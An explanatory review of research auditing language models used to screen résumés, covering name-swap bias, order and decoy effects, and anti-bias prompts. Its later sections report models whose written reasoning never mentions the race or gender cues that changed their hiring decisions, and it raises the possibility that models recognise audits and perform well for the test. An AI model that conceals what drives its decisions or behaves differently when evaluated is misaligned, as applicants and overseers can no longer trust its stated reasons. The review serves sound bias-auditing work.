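Changing the name to one of another race or gender removed, on average, 45.75% of the generated résumés in the top five. When the shortlist held 100 résumés, every model still dropped more than 12% of them.

But swapping one White woman's name for another, matched for frequency, had about the same effect, as did equivalent swaps within the other groups. Adding ten small typing errors to a résumé, or replacing its line breaks with spaces, also had an effect, though generally a smaller one. With Mistral's model, the spacing change alone removed 72.76% of the top five.

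Exclusion is measured only among résumés that already ranked at the top, some by a narrow margin, so an edit can only push them out. The generated résumés also closely resemble one another. Both features raise the exclusion figures, which were indeed lower for résumés from the public collection. Still, a screener that drops an applicant because of line breaks is unreliable, whether or not it is biased.

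The similar exclusion rates might seem to show that there is no group bias. They don't, as a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose that each name shifts a résumé's score by an amount shared by its whole group plus an amount of its own, and that the individual amounts have a standard deviation of σ. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' shared amounts. The typical (root-mean-square) change in score is then:

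- within a group: √(2σ²)
- between groups: √(2σ² + Δ²)

If Δ is half of σ, these come to 1.41σ and 1.50σ, a difference of only 6%. Exclusion rates would look nearly the same even though one group was ranked lower on average. To detect the bias, an auditor has to average the changes over many names, keeping their signs.

Seshadri and colleagues did find that the direction of the name change mattered. In Mistral's model, replacing a man's name with a woman's removed 63% of the résumés in the top five, while the opposite change removed 28%. General fragility alone should affect both about equally. The other three models lost more résumés when a woman's name became a man's. Those three also lost more when a White name became a Black one, while Mistral's model lost more when a Black name became a White one. The models therefore show group effects in addition to fragility, but these effects differ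 by model. When the researchers pooled all versions of each résumé and looked at the top 10%, White women were most often the largest group with Cohere's model and White men with Mistral's.

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tested ColBERTv2, which compares texts word by word instead of using one vector per text. Swapping real names changed the score by 11.4% on average. In the controls, swapping in invented strings of letters changed it by 13.7% and changing a numeral changed it by 1.5%, but each control used only five swaps. In a larger set of 60 names, both the spelling of a name and its race and gender group helped predict part of its effect. Because spelling and group are correlated, the test couldn't separate them.

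### Why scoring audits give different results

The results differ partly because the audits count different things. In the yes-or-no audit by Gao and colleagues, a small shift in a model's assessment usually leaves the answer unchanged. A ranking must order even 80 copies of the same résumé, so a tiny shift can decide which copies pass. Wilson and Caliskan then count how many tests are statistically significant, which depends on sample size. Seshadri and colleagues applied the same kind of test to their own rankings and found unequal representation in 3.66% of cases when they tested each job posting separately. When they pooled the postings by occupation, the figure rose to 30.68%, which they attribute mainly to the measure itself.

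Counting can make a gap look larger, but it can't explain why the gap favours White names. Name frequency might explain this, since the preference reversed when the names were equally common. However, Gao and colleagues used racially distinctive names without matching their frequency in text, and most of the models they tested still didn't favour White names. Embedding models may be more sensitive to frequency than those models.

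Training is another possible reason. Wilson and Caliskan's three models derive from a version of Mistral-7B that had been trained only to predict text. Further training mainly trained them to place matching texts close together and unrelated texts far apart. That task doesn't discourage the use of names, whereas the post-training of chat models might. But only three of the ten base models tested by Bone and colleagues significantly favoured White applicants, so skipping post-training doesn't by itself produce the preference. A fair test would give the same résumés and names to an embedding model and a chat model built on the same base, which none of these audits did.

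Training data can also affect rankings. *ConFit v2* (2025), which presents an embedding model trained to match résumés with jobs, reports that adding gender to the training résumés widened the gender gap in the model's rankings by roughly 6 to 10%. Men had written 72% of those résumés.

The models' age is a weaker explanation. The only model in Gao and colleagues' panel that favoured White names dates from 2023, and the embedding models in the 2024 audit are nearly as old. But Claude 3 Haiku, a chat model from March 2024, is about the same age and showed no significant race gap.

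### Audits of newer systems

The audits from 2026 don't establish whether newer embedding models still favour White names. Kong's test used an older model and measured the size of the changes, not which group gained. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent model, a version of Google's EmbeddingGemma that the researchers had trained further on pairs of jobs and résumés. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They used five jobs and 100 generated candidates, and made nine variants of each candidate with different combinations of gender, North African or French origin, age, place of residence, languages and disability.

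The average score rose by 0.0013 to 0.0074, depending on the variant, but candidates moved an average of four to five places out of 100. Between 84% and 92% of the top ten stayed there. The audit recorded no failures, but its design would miss some kinds of bias. It ranked candidates only against others with the same variant, so a penalty that hit all of them equally would leave the ranks unchanged and could be detected only by comparing scores. The audit also lacked a control for harmless rewording, so the changes in rank may again reflect sensitivity to any change in wording.

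In that system, a language model first reduces each résumé to fields such as role, skills and education, with no field for the name, and only those fields go to the embedding model. Manchanda and Shivaswamy recommend the simpler remedy of deleting names before computing the embedding. This should remove the direct effect of the name, but not every trace of the applicant's group. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained classifiers to predict gender from synthetic applicant profiles using nine embedding models. With the original biographies, the classifiers were right at least 97% of the time. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, they were still right 75% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

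## Audits that make the model choose between candidates

When an employer has one vacancy and several suitable applicants, the simplest way to choose with a language model is to put all the applicants in one prompt and ask which is best. As with ranking by text similarity, a tiny difference can then decide who is chosen. Unlike separate scoring, this method also requires listing the applicants in some order, which can affect the model's choice.

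### Two CVs at a time

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado 2026; preprint 2025) tested 22 models on 70 professions. Language models wrote the ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each profession. Each prompt contained a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and the model had to pick the better-qualified candidate. Rozado then submitted the same two CVs in a fresh conversation with the names swapped, so that a stronger CV helped men and women equally. The design called for 30,800 decisions (22 × 70 × 10 × 2), of which 30,690 were usable.

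The 22 models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and each significantly favoured women. Women led in all 70 professions, though among carpenters their lead could be due to chance. The preference tended to be stronger in professions where more women work. Neither larger models nor those that reason before answering were consistently more even-handed.

Rozado also ran several variations:

| What the model saw | Result |
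|---|---|
| Two CVs with names | Woman chosen 56.9% of the time |
| The same, plus a line stating each candidate's gender | Woman chosen 58.9% of the time |
| No names: the man is always "Candidate A", the woman "Candidate B" | "Candidate A" chosen 52.3% of the time |
| No names: each gender is "Candidate A" equally often | Men and women chosen equally often |
| One CV at a time, to rate from 1 to 10 | Women rated very slightly higher |
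| Two CVs with names, one of them also listing pronouns | Candidate with pronouns chosen 53.0% of the time |

The first experiment with labels shows how easily an audit can go wrong. Men were always "Candidate A", and for that reason alone an auditor who sorted the results by gender would have found them ahead by 4.6 points, even though the models had no way to tell who was a man. Counterbalancing, or giving each label to men and women equally often, removed the gap in every model, which confirms that the design works. The result is weak evidence that hiding names makes a screener fair, because Rozado had asked for CVs without gender cues and real CVs contain many.

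The order of the CVs mattered more than any of this. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured that position. The exception, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the second.

### Order and gender together

With neither effect, each candidate would win half of the time. Being a woman adds 6.9 points to that, and being listed first adds 13.5. If the two effects simply add, a woman's chances are:

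- listed first: 50 + 6.9 + 13.5 = 70.4%
- listed second: 50 + 6.9 − 13.5 = 43.4%

A man listed first is therefore chosen over the woman below him 56.6% of the time, even though the models favour women overall. These figures are averages over the whole experiment, and they follow from the published totals because every prompt had one man and one woman, and each came first equally often. Applying them to a particular pair of equally good candidates assumes that the effects of gender and position are average for that pair, but either could be larger or smaller.

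The effects of order and gender vary between pairs of résumés. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three smaller models choose between invented résumés at four levels of quality. With two weak résumés, GPT-4o-mini always chose the second, regardless of gender. With two good ones, it chose the first candidate 41% of the time when that was the woman and 6% when it was the man. Across all levels, each model's order effect was larger than its gender effect.

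*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a follow-up with 20 models, extended the choices beyond hiring to promotions, loans, university places and other benefits. The models chose women 56.4% of the time and the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. When they chose someone for a layoff, an eviction or another bad outcome, the preference for women disappeared, and the order effect was much weaker or absent. A simple habit of naming whoever comes first should have appeared in both kinds of decision, so it probably doesn't explain the order effect on its own.

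### Are these only tie-breaks?

Rozado's models showed a clear preference for women when they compared CVs, but almost none when they rated the same CVs separately. No single model's difference in ratings was statistically significant. One likely reason is that a scale of 1 to 10 gives many candidates the same mark. If a model prefers one CV by the equivalent of a tenth of a point, it may give both an 8 but can still pick the same one every time it has to choose. Comparisons therefore show the direction of a preference but not its size, so the 56.9% doesn't mean the models rated women much higher.

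One could also object that forcing a choice creates the bias. If two CVs are equally good and the model must pick one, it has only irrelevant details to go by. Rozado concedes that the CVs were closely matched, but points out that finalists for real jobs often are too.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés with a known right answer and let them decline to choose. The researchers started with résumés that met a job's requirements exactly, then made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and weaker versions by removing one to three required ones. In other pairs, the two résumés had different signals of race and gender but the same qualifications in different words, so the right answer was to decline.

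When the candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one at least 98% of the time. When the candidates differed by one, the two models chose the better one 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and on who had generated the résumés. About nine in ten of their errors were refusals to choose, so they rarely picked the weaker candidate. For software jobs, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to choose between equally qualified candidates at least 95% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for Llama 3.1 8B.

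These results support part of the objection. Good models usually rate equal candidates as equal when allowed to, and when one candidate was better, the models wrongly favoured each race and gender at similar rates. But the option to decline did not remove every preference. When awards or memberships made race and gender explicit, the models more often picked a candidate from an equal pair. They wrongly picked White men at a rate of 14%, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When Castleman and colleagues required a choice, the models selected White men least often, although GPT-5 came close to equal rates.

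A preference for one group can do harm even if it only breaks ties. If a model breaks most ties in favour of one group, rather than half as a coin flip would, the other group loses jobs whenever many applicants are about equally qualified.

### Order effects when one candidate is better

Habitually picking the first of two equal candidates would be arbitrary but would not make the hire any worse. Order is a more serious problem if it can make a weaker candidate win. The experiment by Yin and colleagues used résumés of different quality levels, but both résumés in a pair came from the same level, so the levels don't vary the gap in quality between the candidates. The table shows how often each model chose the first résumé when both candidates had the same gender.

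| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first candidate when both were excellent and the second when both were weak. With three candidates, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the one listed in the middle at every quality level except the best. These order effects would probably be weaker for random pairs, because Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither résumé consistently won.

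To find out whether the order of the résumés was overriding a real preference, the researchers raised the temperature, so that answers varied more, and collected 600 answers for each pair, half in each order. A model with no preference between two résumés should choose each about 300 times. The results were compatible with that in seven of the twelve combinations of model and quality level. In the other five, the model chose one résumé significantly more often, by 66% to 34% in the clearest case. At a temperature of zero, the order could still make the model choose the other candidate in those pairs. The candidate it usually preferred was better only by the model's own repeated choices, not by any outside standard.

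*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values expressed in models' choices, favours the more benign explanation that models pick by position when they are indifferent and have no way to say so. Averaging over both orders improved predictions of a model's other choices, and order effects were rarer in larger models. Large models can still show them, though. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to choose paint for a child's room, it picked the first of two suitable colours 91% of the time and the second of two unsuitable ones 98% of the time.

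Better evidence comes from résumés that differ by design. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four recent open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. As in the study by Castleman and colleagues, they added or removed specific qualifications, and the model could declare a tie. All four models chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

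When the stronger résumé came first, those two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win. This figure alone doesn't show that, because some of the remaining answers may have been ties. Some pairs may also have been closer in quality than intended, since 15 experts agreed with the design 81% of the time on average. But an order effect this large is hard to dismiss as tie-breaking between equally strong résumés.

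Overlooked qualifications can't fully explain why the models treated the résumés as equal. When Roy and colleagues asked about each qualification separately, MiniMax-M3 detected the removal of only 26% of the required ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%, but the order of the résumés still strongly affected its choices.

Roy and colleagues also tested lists of four in all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate won most often overall, but had the best chance when listed last. This is the opposite of Rozado's result. The findings on quality may explain the difference, because Rozado's CVs were polished while many of the résumés in this study met only the minimum requirements or fell short of them. Running the same models on both sets would test this explanation. Until then, an employer can't assume that any particular position in the list is an advantage.

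For models in use in 2026, the evidence on order effects is better than the evidence on gender preferences. In addition to the evidence from these four models, Roy and colleagues cite Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of five models for the finding that order preferences and ties can rival the demographic effects an audit is trying to measure. The strong preference for women that Rozado found comes mostly from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and the nearly equal rates for GPT-5 suggest that it isn't universal. None of these audits measured order effects on résumés in the strongest proprietary models of late 2026.

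### Weaker rivals and longer lists

A candidate's chances can also depend on who else applied. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two candidates with opposite strengths, then added a third who was clearly inferior to one of them. Their example is a nursing job for which two skills are equally important:

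| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C, the decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

C is worse than A at both skills, so C should never win. C's application contains no information about A or B. Yet adding such a decoy made the models more likely to choose the candidate it resembled, which in this example is A. This violates a basic rule of consistent choice: an extra option should never make an existing one more likely to win. Marketing researchers have long observed the same effect in human shoppers.

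The effect appeared in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4, where it was larger on average. In the sixth job, mechanical engineer, GPT-4 showed it once the decoy had the same degree as the candidate it resembled. The results are averaged over all orders of the candidates, so order can't explain them, and a warning in the prompt did not remove the effect. Both models date from 2023 and the candidate descriptions were only a few lines long, so the size of the effect may differ for full résumés and newer models. But decoys can easily occur in practice. An applicant's outdated CV may still be in the database alongside the current one, and a dishonest applicant could submit a weaker CV under an invented name.

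Longer lists make the choice harder and can increase the advantage of being listed near the top. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 640 options, only one of them correct. They used diagnoses, search results and other material, but no job applications. On the medical task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640.

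With 160 medical options, Llama 3.1 8B took 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list, and Qwen3-30B took 46%, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Numbering the options backwards didn't remove this preference, so it came from the order and not from the numbers. Padding the prompt with thousands of words of irrelevant text hurt performance much less than adding options, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. The results on position come from small and medium-sized open models, and GPT-5.4 may make its mistakes for other reasons. Even so, an employer who pastes 200 résumés into one prompt has little reason to trust the model's choice.

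### What it costs to remove the order effect

The basic remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order of the candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) did this with 18 models, giving each candidate one point for a win, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss, then averaging the two scores. Averaging cancels any constant advantage from being listed first or second, but it can also hide how the model behaved. If a model always picks whoever comes first, both candidates average 0.5, just as they would if it had called a tie both times.

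An auditor should therefore also report how often swapping the two CVs changes the winner. Rozado's totals imply a minimum. The CV listed first won 63.5% of the time and the CV listed second won 36.5%, a gap of 27 points. A candidate who wins in both orders wins once from each position, so these pairs add nothing to the gap. Swapping the CVs would therefore change the winner in at least 27% of pairs.

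With more than two candidates, an employer can counterbalance the order by rotating the list so that each candidate appears once in every position, comparing every pair in both orders, or using every possible order. The table compares the number of model calls each method requires with the number required to score candidates separately.

| Method | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
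|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list, one order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate scores | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Rotated list | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Every pair, both orders | 2 | 12 | 90 | 9,900 |
| Every possible order | 2 | 24 | 3,628,800 | About 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

Testing every order quickly becomes impossible as the number of candidates grows. Rotating the list takes fewer calls and puts each candidate in every position equally often, but it mostly keeps the same neighbours together, so it doesn't balance which candidate comes just before which. Labels such as "A" and "B" also need counterbalancing, which doubles the calls for a pair from two to four. Swapping the names between the CVs doubles them again to eight. Measuring how much answers vary by chance requires repeating these calls.

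Testing a random sample of orders is a compromise, and Rozado recommends averaging over several. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this with Llama 3.1 8B on lists of 160 search results. The model picked a winner from several shuffled lists, then chose among those winners. This took 5.76 calls on average and raised accuracy from 57.5% to 76.5%. Splitting the list into small groups and letting the winners advance reached 71.0% with 42 calls, but a good result that lost an early round could not return. The gain from shuffling is uncertain, because a repeat with five random seeds gave only 54.4% for the same model, task and list length, and Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

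Scoring each candidate separately avoids the order effect, because no prompt contains two candidates. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, object that the model must then reread the job posting for every applicant and can't take the other applicants into account. Separate scoring does require more reading than ranking one list once, but less than rotating the list so that each résumé appears in every position. For ten applicants, both separate scoring and rotation require reading the posting ten times, but rotation also requires reading each résumé ten times instead of once. Du and Liu instead retrain the model and change how it encodes position, so that a résumé's place in the list matters less. Employers who rent a model from a vendor usually can't do this.

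Scoring candidates separately also has weaknesses, though Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 reflected added or missing qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. After they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. The cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a pass mark chosen for one model may not suit another. Separate scores can also change when a résumé presents the same qualifications differently. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) scored each candidate alone before comparing them, and used flips in the result to detect this sensitivity.

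Averaging a model's choices over the possible orders balances out the advantage of position, but it doesn't give a reason to choose between close candidates. Suppose a model scores Ana 81 and Ben 80 on their résumés, and being listed first adds two points. Ben wins 82 to 81 when he is first, and Ana wins 83 to 80 when she is. Each wins once, so averaging the choices gives a draw, although Ana's résumé scored slightly higher. Choosing one order at random doesn't help either, because it only randomises who gets the two points.

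Yin and colleagues suggest asking the model many times at a higher temperature to reveal its underlying preference. This can work, but small preferences take many calls to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 57-to-43 preference from no preference, an employer would need about 400 answers for one pair of candidates. Even a precisely measured preference may have nothing to do with the job. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although both names suggest a White American man and each appeared equally often on each résumé and in each position.

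## Experiments that change the prompt and the hiring context

The audits described so far mostly change the applicant's name or the order of the applicants and keep the rest of the prompt fixed. But an employer might also describe the company in the prompt or ask for only the best candidates. Employers can also add an anti-bias instruction, telling the model not to let race, gender or similar traits affect its decision. This is the easiest remedy to apply, and early experiments suggested that it worked. Later experiments found that it can fail when the prompt is more like one a real employer would write.

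### The early success of anti-bias instructions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They used 70 yes-or-no questions on matters such as job offers, loans and parole. Each question concerned a person described in one paragraph, and a yes was always good for that person. Filling in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts.

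For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability *p* that the model would answer yes, and converted it to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A group's discrimination score is its average log-odds of a yes minus the average for 60-year-old White men. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. The researchers used log-odds instead of percentages because a gap in percentage points shrinks when nearly everyone gets a yes, even if the model's underlying preference stays the same.

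Without an added instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60. The race and gender effects were generally smaller when a name signalled the group than when the prompt stated it. Two additions to the prompt were especially effective at reducing these biases. One was a statement that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. The other was a claim that they had been included because of a technical quirk, with a request to decide as if the profile had been redacted. With either addition, the average score was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. The new decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model was not just giving everyone the same answer.

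In the same experiment, rewriting the questions in a different style, with no anti-bias instruction, changed the discrimination score by about as much as the choice of instruction did. Emotional language increased the score, and a formal list of facts reduced it. In the teaching audit by Gaebler and colleagues a year later, an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance left GPT-3.5's preferences largely unchanged.

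### Adding a company and a high bar

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether anti-bias instructions still work when the prompt contains the details a real employer would include. It builds on Tamkin and colleagues' experiment and on *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023), which found models robust to changes of race and gender when matching résumés to job categories. Karvonen and Marks cite both studies as evidence that simple instructions are enough, but the abstract by Veldanda and colleagues reports robustness without mentioning any instruction.

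The new experiment used 111 real résumés from information technology workers. The researchers changed the name, pronouns and email address, then asked a model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a stronger warning, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, that also forbids favouring historically disadvantaged groups;
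- a request to check for hidden assumptions, including job requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups;
- a long statement on equal opportunity, which warns that a model may favour one group even with good intentions.

With a basic prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, locations and a passage about its culture from its careers page. The table shows how the race gap changed in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the company was Meta.

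| Prompt | Race gap |
|---|---|
| Basic, yes or no | Close to zero |
| Company details, yes or no | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates |
| Company details, one or two sentences of reasoning first | None measurable |
| Company details, reasoning first, accept only the top 10% | In favour of Black candidates again |

Among the open-weight models, Mistral Small 24B had the largest change in its racial gap, from 2 points in favour of Black candidates to 11. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern and favoured women, but were generally smaller. The largest average gap across all models and prompts was about 12 points, though gaps reached 15 points with some individual instructions.

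Each of these figures averages over all four instructions, with no comparison to a prompt without them. They show that the instructions didn't prevent the gap, but not whether they reduced it. The third instruction may even have contributed to the gap, since a screener that relaxes requirements to avoid excluding minorities could favour them. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the last row of the table because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone when told to accept only the top 10%.

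The published margins of error are probably too narrow. Karvonen and Marks calculated them as if the four instructions were independent runs, but all four used the same résumés. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the true margins would be twice as wide. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the gaps, because whenever one appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women, in every model and with three different companies.

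### Why the gap appeared

Meta's careers page talks about hiring people from all backgrounds, which might lead a model to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks tested this by deleting the section on accessibility and diversity, and the gaps remained about as large. The text they kept still included general phrases such as "serve everyone". But models also favoured Black candidates and women when the employer was Palantir and the job was in Texas, so diversity language is not necessary for the effect.

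The direction may instead come from the model. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares 29 language models and finds that they tend to favour women and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. It traces this to alignment, the part of post-training meant to make models behave as people want. Alignment moved the models' internal representations of race and gender towards higher odds of being hired, and their representation of disability towards lower odds. This supports the post-training explanation more directly than Bone and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, which found no consistent shift on race across ten models.

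If the preference was already in the model, the basic prompt did not reveal it partly because it led the model to accept too many candidates. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with that prompt and 40% with the company details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the result.

Log-odds give a rough idea of how much this matters. At an average acceptance rate of 40%, a gap of 11 points is a difference of about 0.46 in log-odds, which would produce a gap of about 5 points at an acceptance rate of 87%. Mistral's gap with the basic prompt was about 2 points, so the lower acceptance rate explains part of the increase but probably not all of it.

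In a yes-or-no audit, a vendor that tests its screener with a lenient prompt will tend to find a small gap, but an employer who then uses the same model to pick one applicant in ten may get a larger one. A very strict test can also hide a preference. If the researchers had kept Claude Sonnet 4 in the strict test, where it rejected nearly everyone, they would have had little chance of detecting one.

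### An attempt to provoke bias that found little

*Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 preprint, describes an attempt to provoke bias in three current models, one of them open-weight. A positive control first confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality. The audit then used weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and the kind of culture-fit language that employers use. The effects of race and gender were very small and stayed small throughout.

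The models systematically favored candidates who seemed more experienced. Most of this preference came from how the résumés were constructed rather than from age bias, but a modest effect remained with the casual prompt. The open-weight model also responded to a few explicit signals of minority status.

The most obvious difference from the earlier experiment is the models. Karvonen and Marks used models from 2024 and 2025. Some newer models have shown smaller gaps in other audits, including the one by Gao and colleagues. But that audit also found a clear gap in the newest model it tested, so a sample of three models could easily miss some that still have a strong preference.

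The prompts also differed. Besides language about culture fit, Karvonen and Marks added the name and locations of a well-known company, and in some tests demanded exceptional candidates. Weakening the candidates does not necessarily have the same effect as raising the hiring standard. A test's sensitivity depends on how many candidates end up near the threshold for passing, so weakening them makes it more sensitive if they were previously sure to pass, but less sensitive if they become sure to fail.

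Newer models may also recognise the test. Name-swap audits have been famous for two decades, and a résumé from Lakisha next to an instruction about discrimination is an obvious sign of one. Karvonen and Marks note that when a model knows it is being evaluated, its behaviour alone can't easily show whether it is unbiased or merely performing well for the test. There is no evidence that this happened in the 2026 audit. Karvonen and Marks published their code and prompts, so the simplest way to narrow down the explanations would be to run them on the three newer models. If the large gaps returned, the prompts would explain the difference; otherwise the models would, though they might still have recognised the test.

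### Changing the job advert

An employer may also unintentionally influence a screener through the wording of a job advert. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), both at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested this in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, using six small open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. The models played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly to recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates had the same qualifications but differed in stated gender or racial group.

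For gender, the researchers wrote 40 adverts. Some used words associated with dominance and achievement, such as "competitive" and "decisive", while others used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". For race, they wrote 20 pairs of adverts with the same job title. One version in each pair promised equal opportunity and welcomed people from underrepresented backgrounds. The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which earlier research on elite employers had linked to exclusion by race and class.

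The competitive adverts lowered the scores of women, and the adverts about fit and polish lowered those of candidates who were not White. Kitahara and Yamaguchi measure these effects with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither set of scores tends to be higher and 1 if every score in one set is higher than every score in the other. The correlation was 0.31 for women, which means that a random score from the higher set is above a random score from the lower set about 65% of the time, counting each tie as half. For candidates who were not White, it was 0.65 to 0.76, or about 82% to 88% of the time.

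These effects run in the opposite direction from the gaps Karvonen and Marks found. They are also less relevant to ordinary résumé screening than their size suggests, because a further test showed that the stated gender or race was the main cause, and résumés rarely state either. Claude 2.0 also generally reacted more strongly to stated groups than to names. In the gender experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording, for example from Regional Director to Patient Care Coordinator, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of a competitive tone from that of a senior sales or management job. The race experiment avoids this problem by keeping the titles the same.

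A lower score based on race may also not always be a mistake in this task. The models had to judge how well a job suits a person, and a careful human adviser might point out that a Black applicant might well be less happy at a company that wants new staff to mirror its long-standing culture. But a job board that acts on such scores would hide the vacancy from Black job seekers while showing it to equally qualified White ones. People who never see the advert would then be missing from any later comparison of acceptance rates.

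*A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' hiring decisions varied with an applicant's gender and country of origin. Some prompts stated the applicant's group explicitly, and others signaled it with a first name. All four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed some bias and were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

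A single score can hide how much a model's results depend on the prompt. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for use by the Dutch government, uses the same benchmark. For each trait, it takes the largest difference between groups' hiring rates and averages it over two versions of the prompt. A model with a difference of 10 points in one version and none in the other scores 5, as does a model with a difference of 5 points in both. An employer who plans to use only one version needs the separate figures.

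### Reasons that don't mention the name

An employer who reads a model's explanations may not notice that a prompt has unexpectedly brought out a preference. Karvonen and Marks looked only at tests with a significant gap, searching the written reasoning for keywords and having GPT-4o review it. They found no case in which the reasoning mentioned race or gender.

The researchers then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which can write out longer reasoning before it answers. To get a useful number of acceptances, they loosened the demand for top candidates until the model accepted 39%. It accepted Black candidates more often than White candidates, and women more often than men, by 10 to 11 percentage points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the demographic signal, but the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

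One of the 63 was the résumé of an information technology specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model's explanation cited the dated presentation and lack of private-sector experience, but recommended an interview because of the candidate's strong fundamentals and leadership. When the name was Todd Baker, the explanation listed nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, but recommended rejecting him because of the weaknesses. A manager who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

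This example can't show which feature of the name mattered, since the two versions differ in both race and gender. A single changed decision could be noise, but noise alone can't easily produce a 10-point gap. The names must have affected a good share of the decisions, and the explanations never mentioned this effect.

Later work suggests that models often, but not always, fail to mention what influenced their decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for these unmentioned influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a sample of applications and proposes traits that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish. It then writes two versions of each application, one with more of the trait and one with less. The software applies McNemar's test to the pairs whose two versions receive different decisions. It reports a hidden bias if the effect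 is significant and the screening model's reasoning cites the trait as a factor in no more than 30% of those pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to the résumés from Karvonen and Marks, using one software engineering job and seven models. Five models had a hidden preference for women, and five had one for applicants with Black-sounding names or affiliations. The gaps were mostly 3 to 5 points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. As a positive control, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias and keep it out of its reasoning, and the method detected the bias in 85% of cases.

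Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such traits much more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. For instance, it wrote that an applicant called Shanice probably belonged to an underrepresented minority. It sometimes counted such a trait in the applicant's favour and sometimes called it irrelevant. Frequent mentions make a model's decisions easier to question, but not fairer. In hiring, Grok still slightly favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, usually without citing that preference.

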